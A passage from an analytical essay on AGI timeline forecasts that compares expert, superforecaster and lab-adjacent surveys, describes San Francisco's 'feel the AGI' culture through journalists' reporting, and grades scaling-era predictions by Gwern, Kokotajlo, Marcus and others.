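News reports could easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", which leaves out the other 20%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the typical expert gives AGI an even chance by about 2057. By the same arithmetic, the chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions. Legg gives even odds by 2028, and Hassabis said in June 2026 that AGI was three to five years away, or 2029 to 2031. The typical expert's date is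 more than 25 years later than either man's.

The definition explains some of that gap. A single occupation that AI still couldn't do, such as trial lawyer, could delay the date for years after AI had taken over most office work. The panel must also agree that AGI has arrived, and experts can dispute that for a long time, as the arguments over GPT-6 Astra show. By contrast, Legg's "minimal AGI" only has to match a typical person.

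In the same round, panelists also forecast when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. METR, the Berkeley nonprofit in the table, measures AI systems by this kind of task length, which it calls their time horizon. The median expert expected AI to reach the eight-hour mark by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the public in 2037.

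The superforecasters expected AI to do a full day of programming reliably within two years, but did not expect AGI for almost two decades after that. Believers in the San Francisco consensus would accept the first forecast but expect AGI soon after, because they think AI that programs well will speed up AI research. The two sides mostly disagree about how much work remains once AI can program. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have a long timeline because they distrust benchmarks as a guide. In its data, forecasters with short and long timelines predicted 2025's progress about equally well.

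The panel's views have also shifted. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, its members rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. We would expect a shift in this direction if the inside-information explanation were correct. But the shift is small, and the members were rating AI's impact by a fixed year, not predicting when AGI will arrive.

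### Groups closer to the labs

Groups with closer ties to the labs or to the debate about AI risk have much shorter timelines. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks, forecast when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median year for a 50% chance of this was 2033. Individual answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, with the middle half between 2031 and 2036.

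Even here, only 22% of respondents gave AGI an even chance by 2030. But the definition of AGI included physical jobs, and one respondent would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone. That would move a 2033 forecast to 2030–2032.

Differences in definition alone can't easily explain the 17-year gap between these safety leaders and the expert panel. The leaders' definition is harder to meet because it includes construction workers and barbers, but easier because AI can fail at a tenth of all roles and no panel has to vote. Selection is a more natural explanation, since people who think AGI is a century away seldom build a career on preventing it from causing a catastrophe. Some commentators also argued that the organizers had drawn heavily on one intellectual circle and invited fewer people from others, such as academic machine learning.

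The shortest timelines in any of these surveys come from METR's staff. Nikola Jurkovic, who was an intern there, polled employees and reported that more than half had a median forecast before the end of 2030 for AI that could do 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2023. His best guess was that the true share was around 80%, but he warned that the method "wasn't super robust", and he did not publish the individual forecasts. METR's staff measure what the newest models can do, so the poll is consistent with close contact with the evidence shortening timelines. It is equally consistent with people who already had short timelines being more likely to work at METR, a small organization in a city where many people worry about AI.

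More than 300 attendees of the Cerebral Valley conference in San Francisco answered an anonymous poll in 2025, according to The Verge's *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race*. Most were founders of AI companies, and investors were the next largest group. They predicted that OpenAI's revenue would grow by only $10 billion over the next year. The organizers said in Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI* that their audience "was a bit more restrained when given anonymity".

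If incentives explain the short timelines, people should give more modest forecasts when they are anonymous. This poll is one of the few tests of that, but it is a weak one. The organizers had no public forecasts from the same people and compared the answers with their general impression of how AI boosters talk. A founder could also expect AGI by 2030 and still think that OpenAI would lose customers to Anthropic before then.

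### Lab researchers and academics

Interviews are the most useful evidence on why people hold their views, since numbers cannot show this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

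Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. The academics were more divided, and several thought major obstacles remained. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognize such ideas in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating what a doctoral student does, and the former lab employees had mixed views. Almost everyone accepted that AI might be able to improve itself, and only two people clearly dismissed the idea.

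The interviewees offered all four usual explanations for short timelines. One former lab researcher credited firsthand experience, saying people inside the labs had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Lab staff said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, which is a form of social influence. Some mentioned selection, since "deep believers" in academia often leave to join the labs. Skeptics pointed to incentives, because labs answer to investors and gain from exaggerating.

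Academics described pressure in the opposite direction. One professor said skepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticize seem not to know enough. Another participant said researchers who raise the subject risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought academics feared losing funding. If these accounts are right, university surveys may understate how many academics privately take short timelines seriously. Conformity could distort academic opinion too, though critics of San Francisco often treat it as the neutral baseline.

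The interviews cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues found the 182 people they invited through personal contacts and by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", so they probably reached people with an unusual interest in the subject. Claude, an AI model, used the transcripts to sort participants' positions into categories. Only seven participants were lab researchers, so the results for that group would change if two of them changed their minds.

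A larger survey, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, had a similar result. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This contradicts the first tenet of Schmidt's consensus more directly than any forecast does. It is weaker evidence about dates, because a researcher could expect some new method to produce AGI by 2032.

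### Sixty-nine years from a change of wording

Forecasts in the largest survey of AI researchers varied widely with the wording of the question. In autumn 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median forecast was 2047. Others were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and their median was 2116.

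An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. The word "occupation" may bring to mind a surgeon or a priest, who has a body and other people's trust, while "task" suggests something that could be on a test. Respondents asked about occupations had also just been thinking about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated.

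80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports another pair of answers from the survey that cannot both be right. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that machines would do every task better than people by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The case for rapid self-improvement depends on AI doing that job, which the respondents know better than any other. Their typical answer to the broad question is fairly close to the San Francisco view, but their answer about their own profession is firmly skeptical.

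The medians also change quickly. The median date by which machines could do every task fell by 13 years in a single year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Changing a question's wording can therefore shift the answer by four times the gap between the safety leaders' 2033 and the expert panel's 2050. Comparisons are much more reliable when every group answers the same question at the same time. The two surveys that asked people from the AI industry and other experts the same questions at the same time found small differences between the two groups. The large differences come from comparing separate surveys, or from comparing surveys with quotations.

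### Where the respondents live

None of these surveys samples people by place of residence, so none directly tests the claim that people in San Francisco have shorter timelines than similar people elsewhere. Karger and colleagues selected industry staff by employer and included any company with a significant presence in the United States. The standing panel groups its members by profession. METR's staff and the Cerebral Valley audience represent the Bay Area, but nobody asked a matching group in London or New York the same questions.

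The closest thing to a geographic comparison comes from Grace's first survey, in 2016. Researchers from Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. This contradicts the usual picture of American optimism. But the survey grouped researchers by where they had studied as undergraduates, so a graduate of a Beijing university who worked at Google in California counted as Asian.

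The 2025 interviews suggest the reverse pattern. Participants familiar with Chinese AI research described widespread doubt in China about an intelligence explosion, and one professor from China called the country's AI companies "very application oriented". Some Europeans also contrasted their skepticism with Silicon Valley's outlook. These are a few people's impressions of their colleagues, and the study calls its international evidence speculative.

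Field and colleagues compared participants by employer, though they describe their main finding as a schism between Silicon Valley and academia. Their participants included people from Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, both in the Bay Area, and from London-based Google DeepMind. If Stanford's researchers are as skeptical as Princeton's, working at a lab matters more than living near one. If their views are closer to those of OpenAI's researchers, location itself may have an influence. The published interviews are anonymous and do not show which is true.

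## Reporting from San Francisco and the "feel the AGI" culture

Several journalists have spent months or years among San Francisco's AI workers. Their reporting adds to the surveys by describing how people there talk about AGI with each other at work, at home and at parties. Some of the best-known talk goes back to one man at OpenAI.

### From a chant to a joke

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, would climb on tables to talk about the science-fiction future he said was approaching, according to Josh Achiam, who joined the company in 2017. *Ilya Sutskever would get up on tables to give speeches* (2026), a news item from the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, reports Achiam's recollection. "Feel the AGI" became Sutskever's slogan. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that he had led employees in chanting it at the company's 2022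 holiday party, and that staff had turned it into an emoji for their internal chat. He also commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one that works against human interests, and set it on fire.

Hao later wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), for which she interviewed about 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Fortune (2025) highlighted the book's account of a 2023 meeting where Sutskever told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He thought governments would want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection, though using the bunker would be optional. Another researcher told Hao that some colleagues expected AGI to bring "a rapture".

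People retell vivid stories like these more often than they describe ordinary days at the office. The stories also include no predicted dates for AGI. Sutskever, who led the chant, clearly felt that AGI was coming, but his 2025 forecast of 5 to 20 years was longer than most of the lab leaders', so fervor is a poor guide to anyone's forecast.

A second catchphrase dates from the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's support, fired Altman and then took him back. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had ridiculed people who fear AI, posted "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" According to Fortune (2023), Musk replied that something must have scared Sutskever. The question implies that Sutskever acted on a secret discovery.

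In Hao's later reporting, the most famous supposed case of an insider acting on secret evidence looks more like a dispute about whether to trust Altman. Sutskever had told three board members that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", and the board had already found that Altman was not being open with it, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* Sutskever may have seen impressive research as well, but this account doesn't depend on it.

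Both phrases stayed in use after the events. Jasmine Sun writes about San Francisco's AI workers and calls her work an anthropology of disruption. In *agi (disambiguation)*, she lists both phrases among the "vague mantras" that believers repeated during her first years in the city. She concluded that AGI is less a technical milestone than a "shibboleth", a word that shows who belongs to the group.

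Outsiders then began to use the slogan to mock believers. An article in MIT Technology Review that likens belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory opens with the question *Are you feeling it?* Because the phrase can now be sincere, ironic or both, hearing someone use it at a party reveals little about what they expect to happen by 2030.

### Houses, parties and jobs

Many people who worry about AI meet online and end up sharing houses in the Bay Area, and some raise and homeschool their children together. Startup founders also have "hacker houses", many around Alamo Square, in an area nicknamed Cerebral Valley. A resident of one told New York magazine, in *The AI Kids Take San Francisco*, that food and a room were taken care of and the rest was "all social capital".

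Bay Area house parties are familiar enough to have their own satire. In *Another Bay Area House Party*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that every such party must have an "AI Circle", and describes a woman in it whose T-shirt reads "SCALE IS ALL YOU NEED".

Expecting AGI before other people do carries status. In *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, a guide to the slang of 2025, Sun explains that an "NPC" is a background character in a video game and, by extension, a person who drifts through life. Sun's NPCs watch Marvel movies, collect a 5% raise each year and "don't know that AGI is coming". Sun is teasing, but the joke depends on the idea that knowing about AGI makes someone more interesting than their neighbors.

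In the same guide, a "doomer" is the lowest-status thing a person can be, even though a typical doomer expects very powerful AI soon and is frightened by it. The insult is aimed at people who want to slow AI down, not at those who merely think AGI is far away. Sun also told 80,000 Hours that the label is mostly used in startups and venture capital, and carries less weight inside the labs, where many researchers share the doomers' worries. Reporters have written much less about what happens to a lab employee who says AGI will take 30 years, though that case matters most for judging a claim about short timelines.

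Outside San Francisco, people can face the opposite pressure. Sun said in that interview that journalists mock colleagues who take existential risk seriously, and that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it's just marketing. A reporter in New York who privately expects AGI by 2030 therefore has a reason to keep quiet about it.

The strongest evidence that the culture affects behavior comes from career choices. A doctoral student in AI at Berkeley told Sun that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early to join AI labs and had shaped their dissertations to get hired. Sun thinks ordinary interest in money can't explain a movement of that size. In her view, many people now believe that without shares in an AI company, they and their children will have no economic power after AGI.

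That may be right, but it is hard to tell, because a student with no opinion about AGI might leave a doctorate for much less than the labs pay. According to Sun, labs have offered some researchers packages worth $100 million, and a young man at a book club was embarrassed that his OpenAI bonus would bring him only an extra $300,000.

People tie other life decisions more directly to the date they expect AGI. In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, a New York Times essay (Sun, 2026), a 23-year-old founder who dropped out of Stanford says his friends see this year as a person's "last chance to be a part of the innovation". The "permanent underclass" is everyone who fails to build up wealth before machines can do all the work. Some startups advertise a 996 schedule, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, and some of their workers say they are saving up before AGI arrives.

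Sun thinks most of this is signaling, and says many of the supposed 996ers are at the gym on company time. She told 80,000 Hours that most people who joke about the underclass don't literally believe in it, but that she has heard enough private conversations about career choices to take the joke "somewhat seriously". The investor Hunter Walk (2025) had a similar doubt about her slang guide. He wrote that what she described was definitely real, but asked whether it was also true.

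Sun (2026) explains in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* that her essay for the Times rests on more than 50 interviews over two and a half months. She observes that people in the industry were gloomier about jobs in private, and "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". If they were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract money, we might expect them to sound more alarmed in public than in private.

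The anonymous poll at the Cerebral Valley conference seemed to show the reverse, with people more restrained when nobody could identify them, but it was about OpenAI's revenue, while Sun's sources were talking about unemployment. A company's staff have a reason to play up growth and play down layoffs, because promising growth helps the company and promising layoffs hurts it. Neither the poll nor Sun's reporting shows whether they privately expect AGI sooner or later than they say in public.

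### How one reporter changed her mind

Sun wrote down how her own views changed. For her first two years in San Francisco she avoided people who talked about the singularity. Then, "one by one, more folks I know started converting". One friend came to the city to decide whether to leave finance for a frontier lab, and wondered whether AI would be revolutionary or a normal technology like the internet. Sun began asking for introductions to the "most AGI-pilled person you know" (the most convinced believer), read the forum posts and papers that believers recommended, and used language models every day. She ended up thinking that AI really matters, but she did not call herself a believer and still found a runaway intelligence explosion improbable.

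This is roughly what the social explanation predicts, since Sun's views moved toward her friends' after she lived among them. But her reading and her experience with the tools also changed in the same period, and either could have changed her views on its own. She never gives a year for AGI, before or after, so we can't tell how much her views changed.

Seeking out the most AGI-pilled people was a sensible way for her to understand their belief, but a bad way to learn how common it was, because it left out everyone with a moderate view. She later interviewed lab researchers, including friends, acquaintances and strangers, which was better but still not a random sample.

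Reporting like this can establish that the pressures exist, because witnesses describe the houses, the jokes and the career changes, but it can't measure how many years those pressures take off anyone's timeline. Measuring that would require recording newcomers' forecasts when they arrive, asking again a year or two later, and comparing the changes with those of similar people who stayed in Chicago or Toronto. Laboratory experiments on group discussion make such before-and-after comparisons, but not of AI researchers' timelines.

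### The gap in use

On January 25, 2026, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times and co-host of the podcast *Hard Fork*, posted that he had "never seen such a yawning inside/outside gap" in AI adoption. He wrote that people in San Francisco were letting "multi-agent claudeswarms" (teams of AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude) manage their lives, and were consulting chatbots before every decision. He worried that employers elsewhere had restricted the tools so tightly that a generation of office workers might never fully catch up.

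Gizmodo responded by listing what people were making with AI. Roose had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build an app in about two hours that saves articles to read later, like the discontinued app Pocket. His listeners had made a wallpaper calculator and a game to get children to do housework. Gizmodo called this "giving themselves busywork for fun". It added that people in San Francisco naturally think AI is close to becoming a god because it is close to becoming a software engineer, and many of them see software engineers as gods.

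The serious argument behind the joke is that San Francisco is full of programmers, and programming is one of the things AI does best. They may see how quickly AI is taking over their own work and assume that everyone else's will follow at the same speed. Gizmodo's own example, that Claude Code could not keep a werewolf dummy standing on a lawn at Halloween, was less helpful. Most definitions of AGI leave out physical work, so a machine could meet them and still be unable to use a power drill.

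Events over the following months supported Roose's view that the tools were useful. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by the time of Sun's essay in April, largely because of agents it sells to businesses, and few businesses would spend that much on tools that produced only busywork. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of the payments company Block, laid off nearly half its staff and told Wired that coding agents had opened up new ways to structure a company. People in San Francisco had noticed that the tools were useful before most others did. But sales on that scale also mean that the tools were spreading quickly, which weakens the case for Roose's fear that outsiders would never catch up.

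The believers' heavy use of AI is a better argument for their view than their slogans are. Sun reports that many engineers at Anthropic run several Claude agents at once and leave them working overnight. Someone who does that every day learns where the agents fail as well as where they succeed. Tejal Patwardhan, who leads evaluations at OpenAI, told Sun about a test drawn from 44 occupations. When OpenAI released the test, no model matched human experts, but within months one was winning more than 80% of its comparisons with professionals. A colleague of Patwardhan's who used to be a banker "keeps being shocked" by how much of her old work the models can do.

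The houses and parties can spread that sort of knowledge too. On his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith described Cerebral Valley as an urban economist's dream, where people in the same industry live close together and pass on both what they can write down and what they can't. A guest may leave the AI Circle with only a slogan, or with a working method that will reach the rest of the country in six months, and a reporter there would have trouble telling which.

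Even so, experience with today's tools is only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive. It shows what AI can do now and, for someone who has used several generations of models, how quickly it has improved, but not whether the improvement will continue. So two engineers who use the same agents could reasonably give dates ten years apart.

The city itself may also change what seems plausible. In the Fortune article *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, technology editor Alexei Oreskovic (2026) describes humanoid robots fighting in a former mattress showroom, billboards urging employers to "stop hiring humans", and a company reportedly paying people $20 an hour to walk robot dogs. Oreskovic finds it harder and harder to know which parts of the imagined future to laugh at.

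San Francisco residents have an advantage in judging driverless cars, which they see every day and many other Americans have never seen. But after watching several absurd ideas come true, they may become too generous to the next one, such as a Palo Alto startup's plan for people to control computers by snorting nanoparticles.

Using AI, liking it and expecting AGI soon are also different things, though journalists sometimes treat them as the same. In March 2026, The Information called the difference in enthusiasm between Silicon Valley and the rest of the world "chasmic". Its examples included a playwright at an Oscar party who likened Altman to a Nazi propagandist, and gamers who hated the look of Nvidia's new graphics software. Their dislike of AI doesn't mean they thought it was weak, since a screenwriter, for example, may detest AI because he expects it to take his job within three years.

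### Rivals with the same premise

San Francisco's AI scene is also bitterly divided. The publisher's NetGalley description of Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, which came out in the fall of 2026, describes "accelerationists" in hacker houses and "doomers" at safety summits who "battle each other for supremacy". NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) reports that the billionaires behind the technology have also been fighting for a decade or more over whether it could escape human control.

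People in this group argue too much to be simply repeating each other, but they argue mostly about whether AGI will be good and whether anyone should slow it down. When Sun asked about jobs, she heard the same bleak forecast from engineers and investors, doomers and accelerationists, leftists and libertarians. If a doomer and an accelerationist both expect AGI in 2029, they have little reason to check each other's date.

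Doomers would be relieved to learn that AGI was 30 years away, because researchers would have more time to make it safe. Wishful thinking therefore can't easily explain their short timelines, though social influence and selection still can.

Roose and Sun are both close to the San Francisco scene they describe, and their agreement about it is not fully independent evidence. Sun wrote to Roose for advice when she was a college freshman and later interviewed him for her newsletter, where she praised his books as immersive and "almost ethnographic". For the first book, he went undercover at an evangelical university. Immersion gives a reporter access that a visitor wouldn't have, but it also exposes the reporter to the same friends, tools and rumors as everyone else there.

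### A conference in San Diego

A larger and more ordinary crowd of AI researchers gathered in San Diego in December 2025 for NeurIPS, the field's most important academic conference. More than 20,000 came, along with some recruiters, investors and reporters, according to The Logic (2025). The Atlantic reported little interest in AGI among the researchers there. Only two of the more than 5,600 papers presented as posters had AGI in the title. In an informal survey of 115 attendees, more than a quarter did not know what AGI stood for.

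The titles are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers name papers after the specific problem they worked on. Few cancer researchers put "curing cancer" in a title. The labs also keep much of their most advanced work private, so it would not have been on the posters. The survey was small, but it is better evidence. Someone who doesn't recognize the abbreviation is probably not discussing timelines over dinner, and it would be hard to find many such people at an AI party in San Francisco.

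In *Live from NeurIPS*, circecular complains that people at the conference read the employer on a stranger's badge before looking at their face, to decide whether the person is worth knowing. A prestigious employer therefore confers status among AI researchers well outside San Francisco, even in a crowd that seldom talks about AGI.

The conference is consistent with the survey from earlier that year, in which most researchers doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI. Both suggest that only some AI researchers talk about AGI the way people in San Francisco do. Both also predate the surge in agent use that Roose described in January 2026 and the models released since, so a reporter who repeated the survey at this year's conference might get a different answer.

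## Forecasts made between GPT-2 and GPT-4

Aschenbrenner credited the believers in San Francisco with being right about scaling while others scoffed. Forecasts made between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019 and its release of GPT-4 in March 2023 are a good test of this claim, because many of them have come due.

A forecast counts here only if someone wrote it down at a known date and it could have turned out false. This rule excludes famous statements on both sides. Sutskever told The New Yorker in 2019 that GPT-2, given enough data and computing power, would "do amazing things", and no result could have proved him wrong. A skeptic who says a model lacks "genuine comprehension" but names no test for it can't be proved wrong either. Where each forecaster lived also matters, because if believers elsewhere did as well as believers in San Francisco, living in the city doesn't explain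 how well they did.

### What the scaling laws predicted

The most exact forecast of the period was an equation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next word or piece of a word in text it has not seen. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power:

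L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the computing power spent on training, and C₀ is a constant of about 310 million petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.) The equation assumes that researchers choose the best model size for the computing power they have and that they have plenty of text. Because the exponent is small, ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by only about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the amount of text and for model size, where doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as diminishing returns, which is accurate if loss is what matters. Believers and skeptics disagreed about whether a small fall in loss could bring a large gain in ability.

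The first big test came four months later, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Training it took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, for which the equation gives a loss of 1.76. A curve fitted to GPT-3's own results gives 1.73. The two curves are based on somewhat different text, so the comparison is approximate, but the trend had clearly continued.

The equation doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 1.76 can do. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks. They compared loss to economic growth, which can rise smoothly for decades without showing which inventions are behind it. Someone who trusted the equation completely in January 2020 would have known roughly how well GPT-3 would predict text, but not that it could learn a new task from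 a few examples.

Kaplan and colleagues also made mistakes. They advised labs to use most of any extra computing to train larger models, so that a lab with ten times as much computing would train a model five times as big on only twice as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind in London found that models and text should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own equations contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing. They guessed that language models of this type might reach their best possible performance there, though the figure could be ten times too high or too low. This guess was too cautious about scaling. By public estimates, GPT-4 used more than 20 times that much computing, and it was far better than GPT-3.

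"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" came mostly from researchers at OpenAI in San Francisco, although one of them, Jared Kaplan, was also a physicist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. The paper came out four months before GPT-3, so anyone in the world could have used its equation for predicting a language model's loss.

### Gwern and Kokotajlo

Gwern, a pseudonymous blogger who did not live in the Bay Area at the time, did more than any other writer to turn the equation into a view of the future. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which Gwern wrote after GPT-3 came out, argued that intelligence might be little more than simple learning methods applied on a vast scale, and that models 100 to 1,000 times larger were affordable and worth building.

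Gwern was right that labs could go much further, but he had not foreseen GPT-3. He had thought the curves were starting to bend, and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. He wrote that nobody he knew of had predicted quantitatively that this would happen when it did. He then calculated that a GPT-4 with 1,000 times the compute would have a loss of about 1.24, but said he didn't know what such a model would be able to do.

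He also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss. He seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in nats, a larger unit. Measured in the same unit, the loss fell by only about a quarter, which makes the accompanying jump in ability even more surprising.

Gwern was worse at predicting what companies would do. In 2020 he thought few organizations would change their research plans because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, he expected large technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later, and they rushed to compete with it. Gwern has since labeled this his most important wrong prediction. He also expected no major progress in self-driving cars, shortly before driverless taxis became common in San Francisco. But in the same list he suggested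 that AI might be close to a breakthrough in mathematics, and within about a month a model scored seven times the previous record on a leading math test.

Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", from August 2021, was more ambitious. It was a year-by-year story of how AI would develop over the next five years. Kokotajlo was then working for a London research group, and joined OpenAI the following year. He described chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and "bureaucracies" of models that check one another's work. Both now exist, as chain of thought and agent frameworks.

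*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. Of these, 19 were fully correct, 9 were partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The fully correct share fell the further ahead he predicted, from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. One of his most impressive correct predictions was that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

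That is a very good result for a detailed story written before ChatGPT, but the grading was informal. The reviewer spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. He or she then changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of Kokotajlo's later scenario AI 2027. Some predictions were also hard to get wrong, such as "The hype is building" for 2022.

Kokotajlo reviewed his story in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024 and AI propaganda to split Americans into separate versions of the internet, but neither happened. He thought he had been lucky to get so many of the exact years right. He said he had made his predictions by looking at existing technology and asking what the obvious next step was. He had also extended published trends in model size,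 and neither method required a source inside a lab.

### What the skeptics predicted

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who taught for many years at New York University, was the best-known skeptic. He also ran a robotics company in California, so he was not quite an outsider. In January 2020, he published an essay in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, in which he gave GPT-2 the beginnings of simple stories and let it continue them. In a story where one trophy was added to two on a table, GPT-2 made the total five, and in another with one cookie on each of four plates, it counted 24 cookies. It scored about 21% on a small test he designed. Marcus concluded that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

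Marcus was right about GPT-2. But GPT-3 came out within months, and when readers gave it his examples, it handled most of them well. Scott Alexander, who lives in the Bay Area, described the pattern in *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. Someone, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that a model fails and says they require true intelligence. A larger model then does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander predicted that larger models would likewise fix the flaws of the image generator DALL-E.

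In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was "genuinely better" and more likely to get any given example right, but denied that this solved the underlying problem. He may have been right, but he had replaced a claim anyone could check with one that was much harder to check. The later examples were also a skewed sample, because he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis first tried their GPT-3 questions on a related system and dropped those it answered sensibly. That is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are.

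Marcus's essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, came out in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. The text is more tentative than the title. It says only that "we may already be running into scaling limits", and gives no date. Marcus thought scaling was starting to falter in some areas, including reasoning and common sense. Reasoning was a bad choice, because the leap in mathematics came less than four months later. He had a better case on truthfulness, since GPT-4 still made things up.

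Marcus has since defended the essay. In *Two years later*, he wrote that scaling had "undeniably helped" but had not solved any of the problems he had listed. He also told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim is much weaker than the one in the title, and GPT-4 could not have refuted it.

Yann LeCun, who worked for Facebook but lived in New York, made a riskier forecast. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object resting on a table will move if someone pushes the table, so a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it. He was wrong about this example, since by the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's models correctly answered what would happen to the object. One correct answer doesn't settle his broader argument about learning from the physical world, particularly as the model may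 have been trained on a transcript of the interview.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, had won all his public bets that had come due. ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam, so in January 2023 he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five out of six of Caplan's exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm about two months later. That one grade did not decide the bet, but it came almost six years before the deadline.

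The most precise skeptical forecast is in the essay *larger language models may disappoint you*. It accepts from the scaling laws that loss will keep falling, but predicts that the resulting models "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not". The doubt was reasonable, because Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether lower loss would bring new abilities. GPT-4 made the forecast look wrong, though the essay did not name a test that would settle the question.

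The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker also doubted that each new model would avoid the last one's blunders. He observed in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs. A year earlier, in San Francisco, Sam Altman had written that computers would be reading legal documents and giving medical advice within a few years. Altman was right about what people would use AI for. By the spring of 2023, lawyers were writing briefs with ChatGPT, and a New York judge fined two of them for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

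### The contest on math and exam questions

A collection of quoted forecasts depends on which ones the collector chose to include. Two forecasting contests from the period avoid this problem because the organizers set the questions in advance and scored every participant.

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the first. In August 2021 he paid for forecasts of the best scores that any AI would reach on four tests by the end of June 2022 and in each of the three years after. MATH consists of competition problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level. The other two tests measured video recognition and resistance to images that someone has altered to fool a model. Experienced forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 on each question. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reported the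 first results:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Altered images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. They had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025.

The size of the MATH error was partly luck, because Google published the winning result on the day the question closed. If Google had published a day later, the measured error would have been much smaller, though the forecasters would still have underestimated how fast AI was improving. Models became capable faster than forecasters expected, but the result for altered images shows that they became robust more slowly, and Marcus had complained mainly about reliability.

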